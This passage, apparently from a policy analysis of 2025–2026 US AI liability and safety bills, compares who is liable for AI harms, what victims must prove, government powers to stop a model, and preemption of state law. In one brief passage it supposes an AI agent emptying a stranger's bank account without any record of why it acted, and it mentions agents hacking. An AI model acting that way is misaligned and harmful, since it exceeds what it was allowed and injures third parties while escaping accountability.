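| RISE Act (2025) | Developers that publish their documents | Errors during professional use | Recklessness ends the immunity |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers, and some deployers | Almost any injury from an AI product | Carelessness for some claims, none for a defective product |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (2026) | Developers and users of agents | Hacking | Recklessness creates liability |
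| CLAIM Act draft (2026) | Developers of agents | Harm by agents, including to third parties | None required |

The RISE Act would protect a merely careless developer from suits over professional use. Hawley and Murphy's bill, if it requires recklessness, would not add to the claims that victims of such a developer already have under state law.

### What advocacy groups want victims to prove

The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) endorsed the AI LEAD Act and its use of product liability. Groups concerned with catastrophic risk have tended to ask for stricter terms. The Future of Life Institute (2026), for example, would not require victims of a catastrophe to prove a defect.

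The difference partly reflects which victims the groups have in mind. Product liability suits the families Tech Justice Law Project represents better than it suits a stranger whose bank account an AI agent has emptied. The families can point to a child's conversations with a chatbot and to a missing safeguard, while the stranger may have no record of what the agent was told or why it acted.

Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, called for changes that would make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, raised a more basic problem. He told Bloomberg it was still unsettled whether companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models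 to do. If he is right, the administration is relying on liability to deter harm when nobody can yet estimate how strong a deterrent it is.

### When could the government stop a model?

The government has already blocked access to a model without any of these bills. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called this a de facto licensing regime and objected that officials had improvised it under legally questionable powers and denied the company due process.

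Eight days earlier, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Independent auditors licensed by the government would check whether the plans were adequate. Developers would not need a license for their models.

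Violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, the amount Hawley's testing bill sets as its minimum. Bullock also points out that the draft is unclear about what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate. The developer could be penalized for refusing to hire an auditor, but might not have to act on the auditor's advice. He still considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, partly because the government would build up expertise it may need later.

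In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering a different arrangement, a "duty of care" for AI companies. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which is a weaker power than stopping a release. Negligence law also requires reasonable care, but there a victim's lawyer usually questions the developer after an injury, while under this proposal an official could do so before one.

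Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let the government block models. According to The Next Web, the government would first have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A government without regular access to unreleased models might not learn of a danger early enough to gather that evidence and prevent the harm. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

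On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act, which they have not yet introduced. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It also promises due process but does not say whether a judge would have to agree first. Developers would have to report incidents and let outsiders check their safety work, which would give the government regular information to work from.

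Anthropic's draft and the SAFE AI outline would both let developers release a model unless the government acted to stop it. If officials were unsure about a model or too busy to review it, developers could release it under either proposal but not under licensing.

### Lawsuits and state laws under the wider proposals

Blackburn's draft is unusual among the wider proposals because it would give victims broad new rights to sue. The Obernolte–Trahan draft relies on penalties, and Trahan put her plan for victims in the separate CLAIM Act four months later. The SAFE AI sponsors' announcement mentions civil penalties but no lawsuits by victims. Reported Senate talks centered on the commerce secretary, and the reported terms of Anthropic's draft centered on the government's powers and state law.

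Most people injured by AI would therefore still depend on state law, so preemption matters as much to them as any new federal claim. For three years, the Obernolte–Trahan draft would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. General laws would still apply, so a family could sue a chatbot company for negligence.

State liability laws written for AI would be less safe from federal preemption. Bullock expects courts to judge a law by its practical effect, whatever its wording, so a law that companies could obey only by changing how they train models would probably be preempted. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophes would be vulnerable because it covers training as well as release. In *Riegel*, the medical device case, the Supreme Court treated the duties that tort law imposes as state requirements that federal law could displace. That weakens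 an argument a state might make, that liability doesn't forbid any way of training a model and only makes the company pay for the results.

Preemption drew far more criticism than any other part of the draft. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). His group had already been running ads against preemption in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but also opposed preemption. A group of House Democrats working on AI policy refused to support the draft, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft*, 2026). Bullock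 admired the federal half of the draft but thought preemption made the draft harmful overall.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company called that part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, as Durbin and Hawley did. Under their outline, a state could adopt strict liability for frontier models while the federal government kept an emergency power to stop a model.
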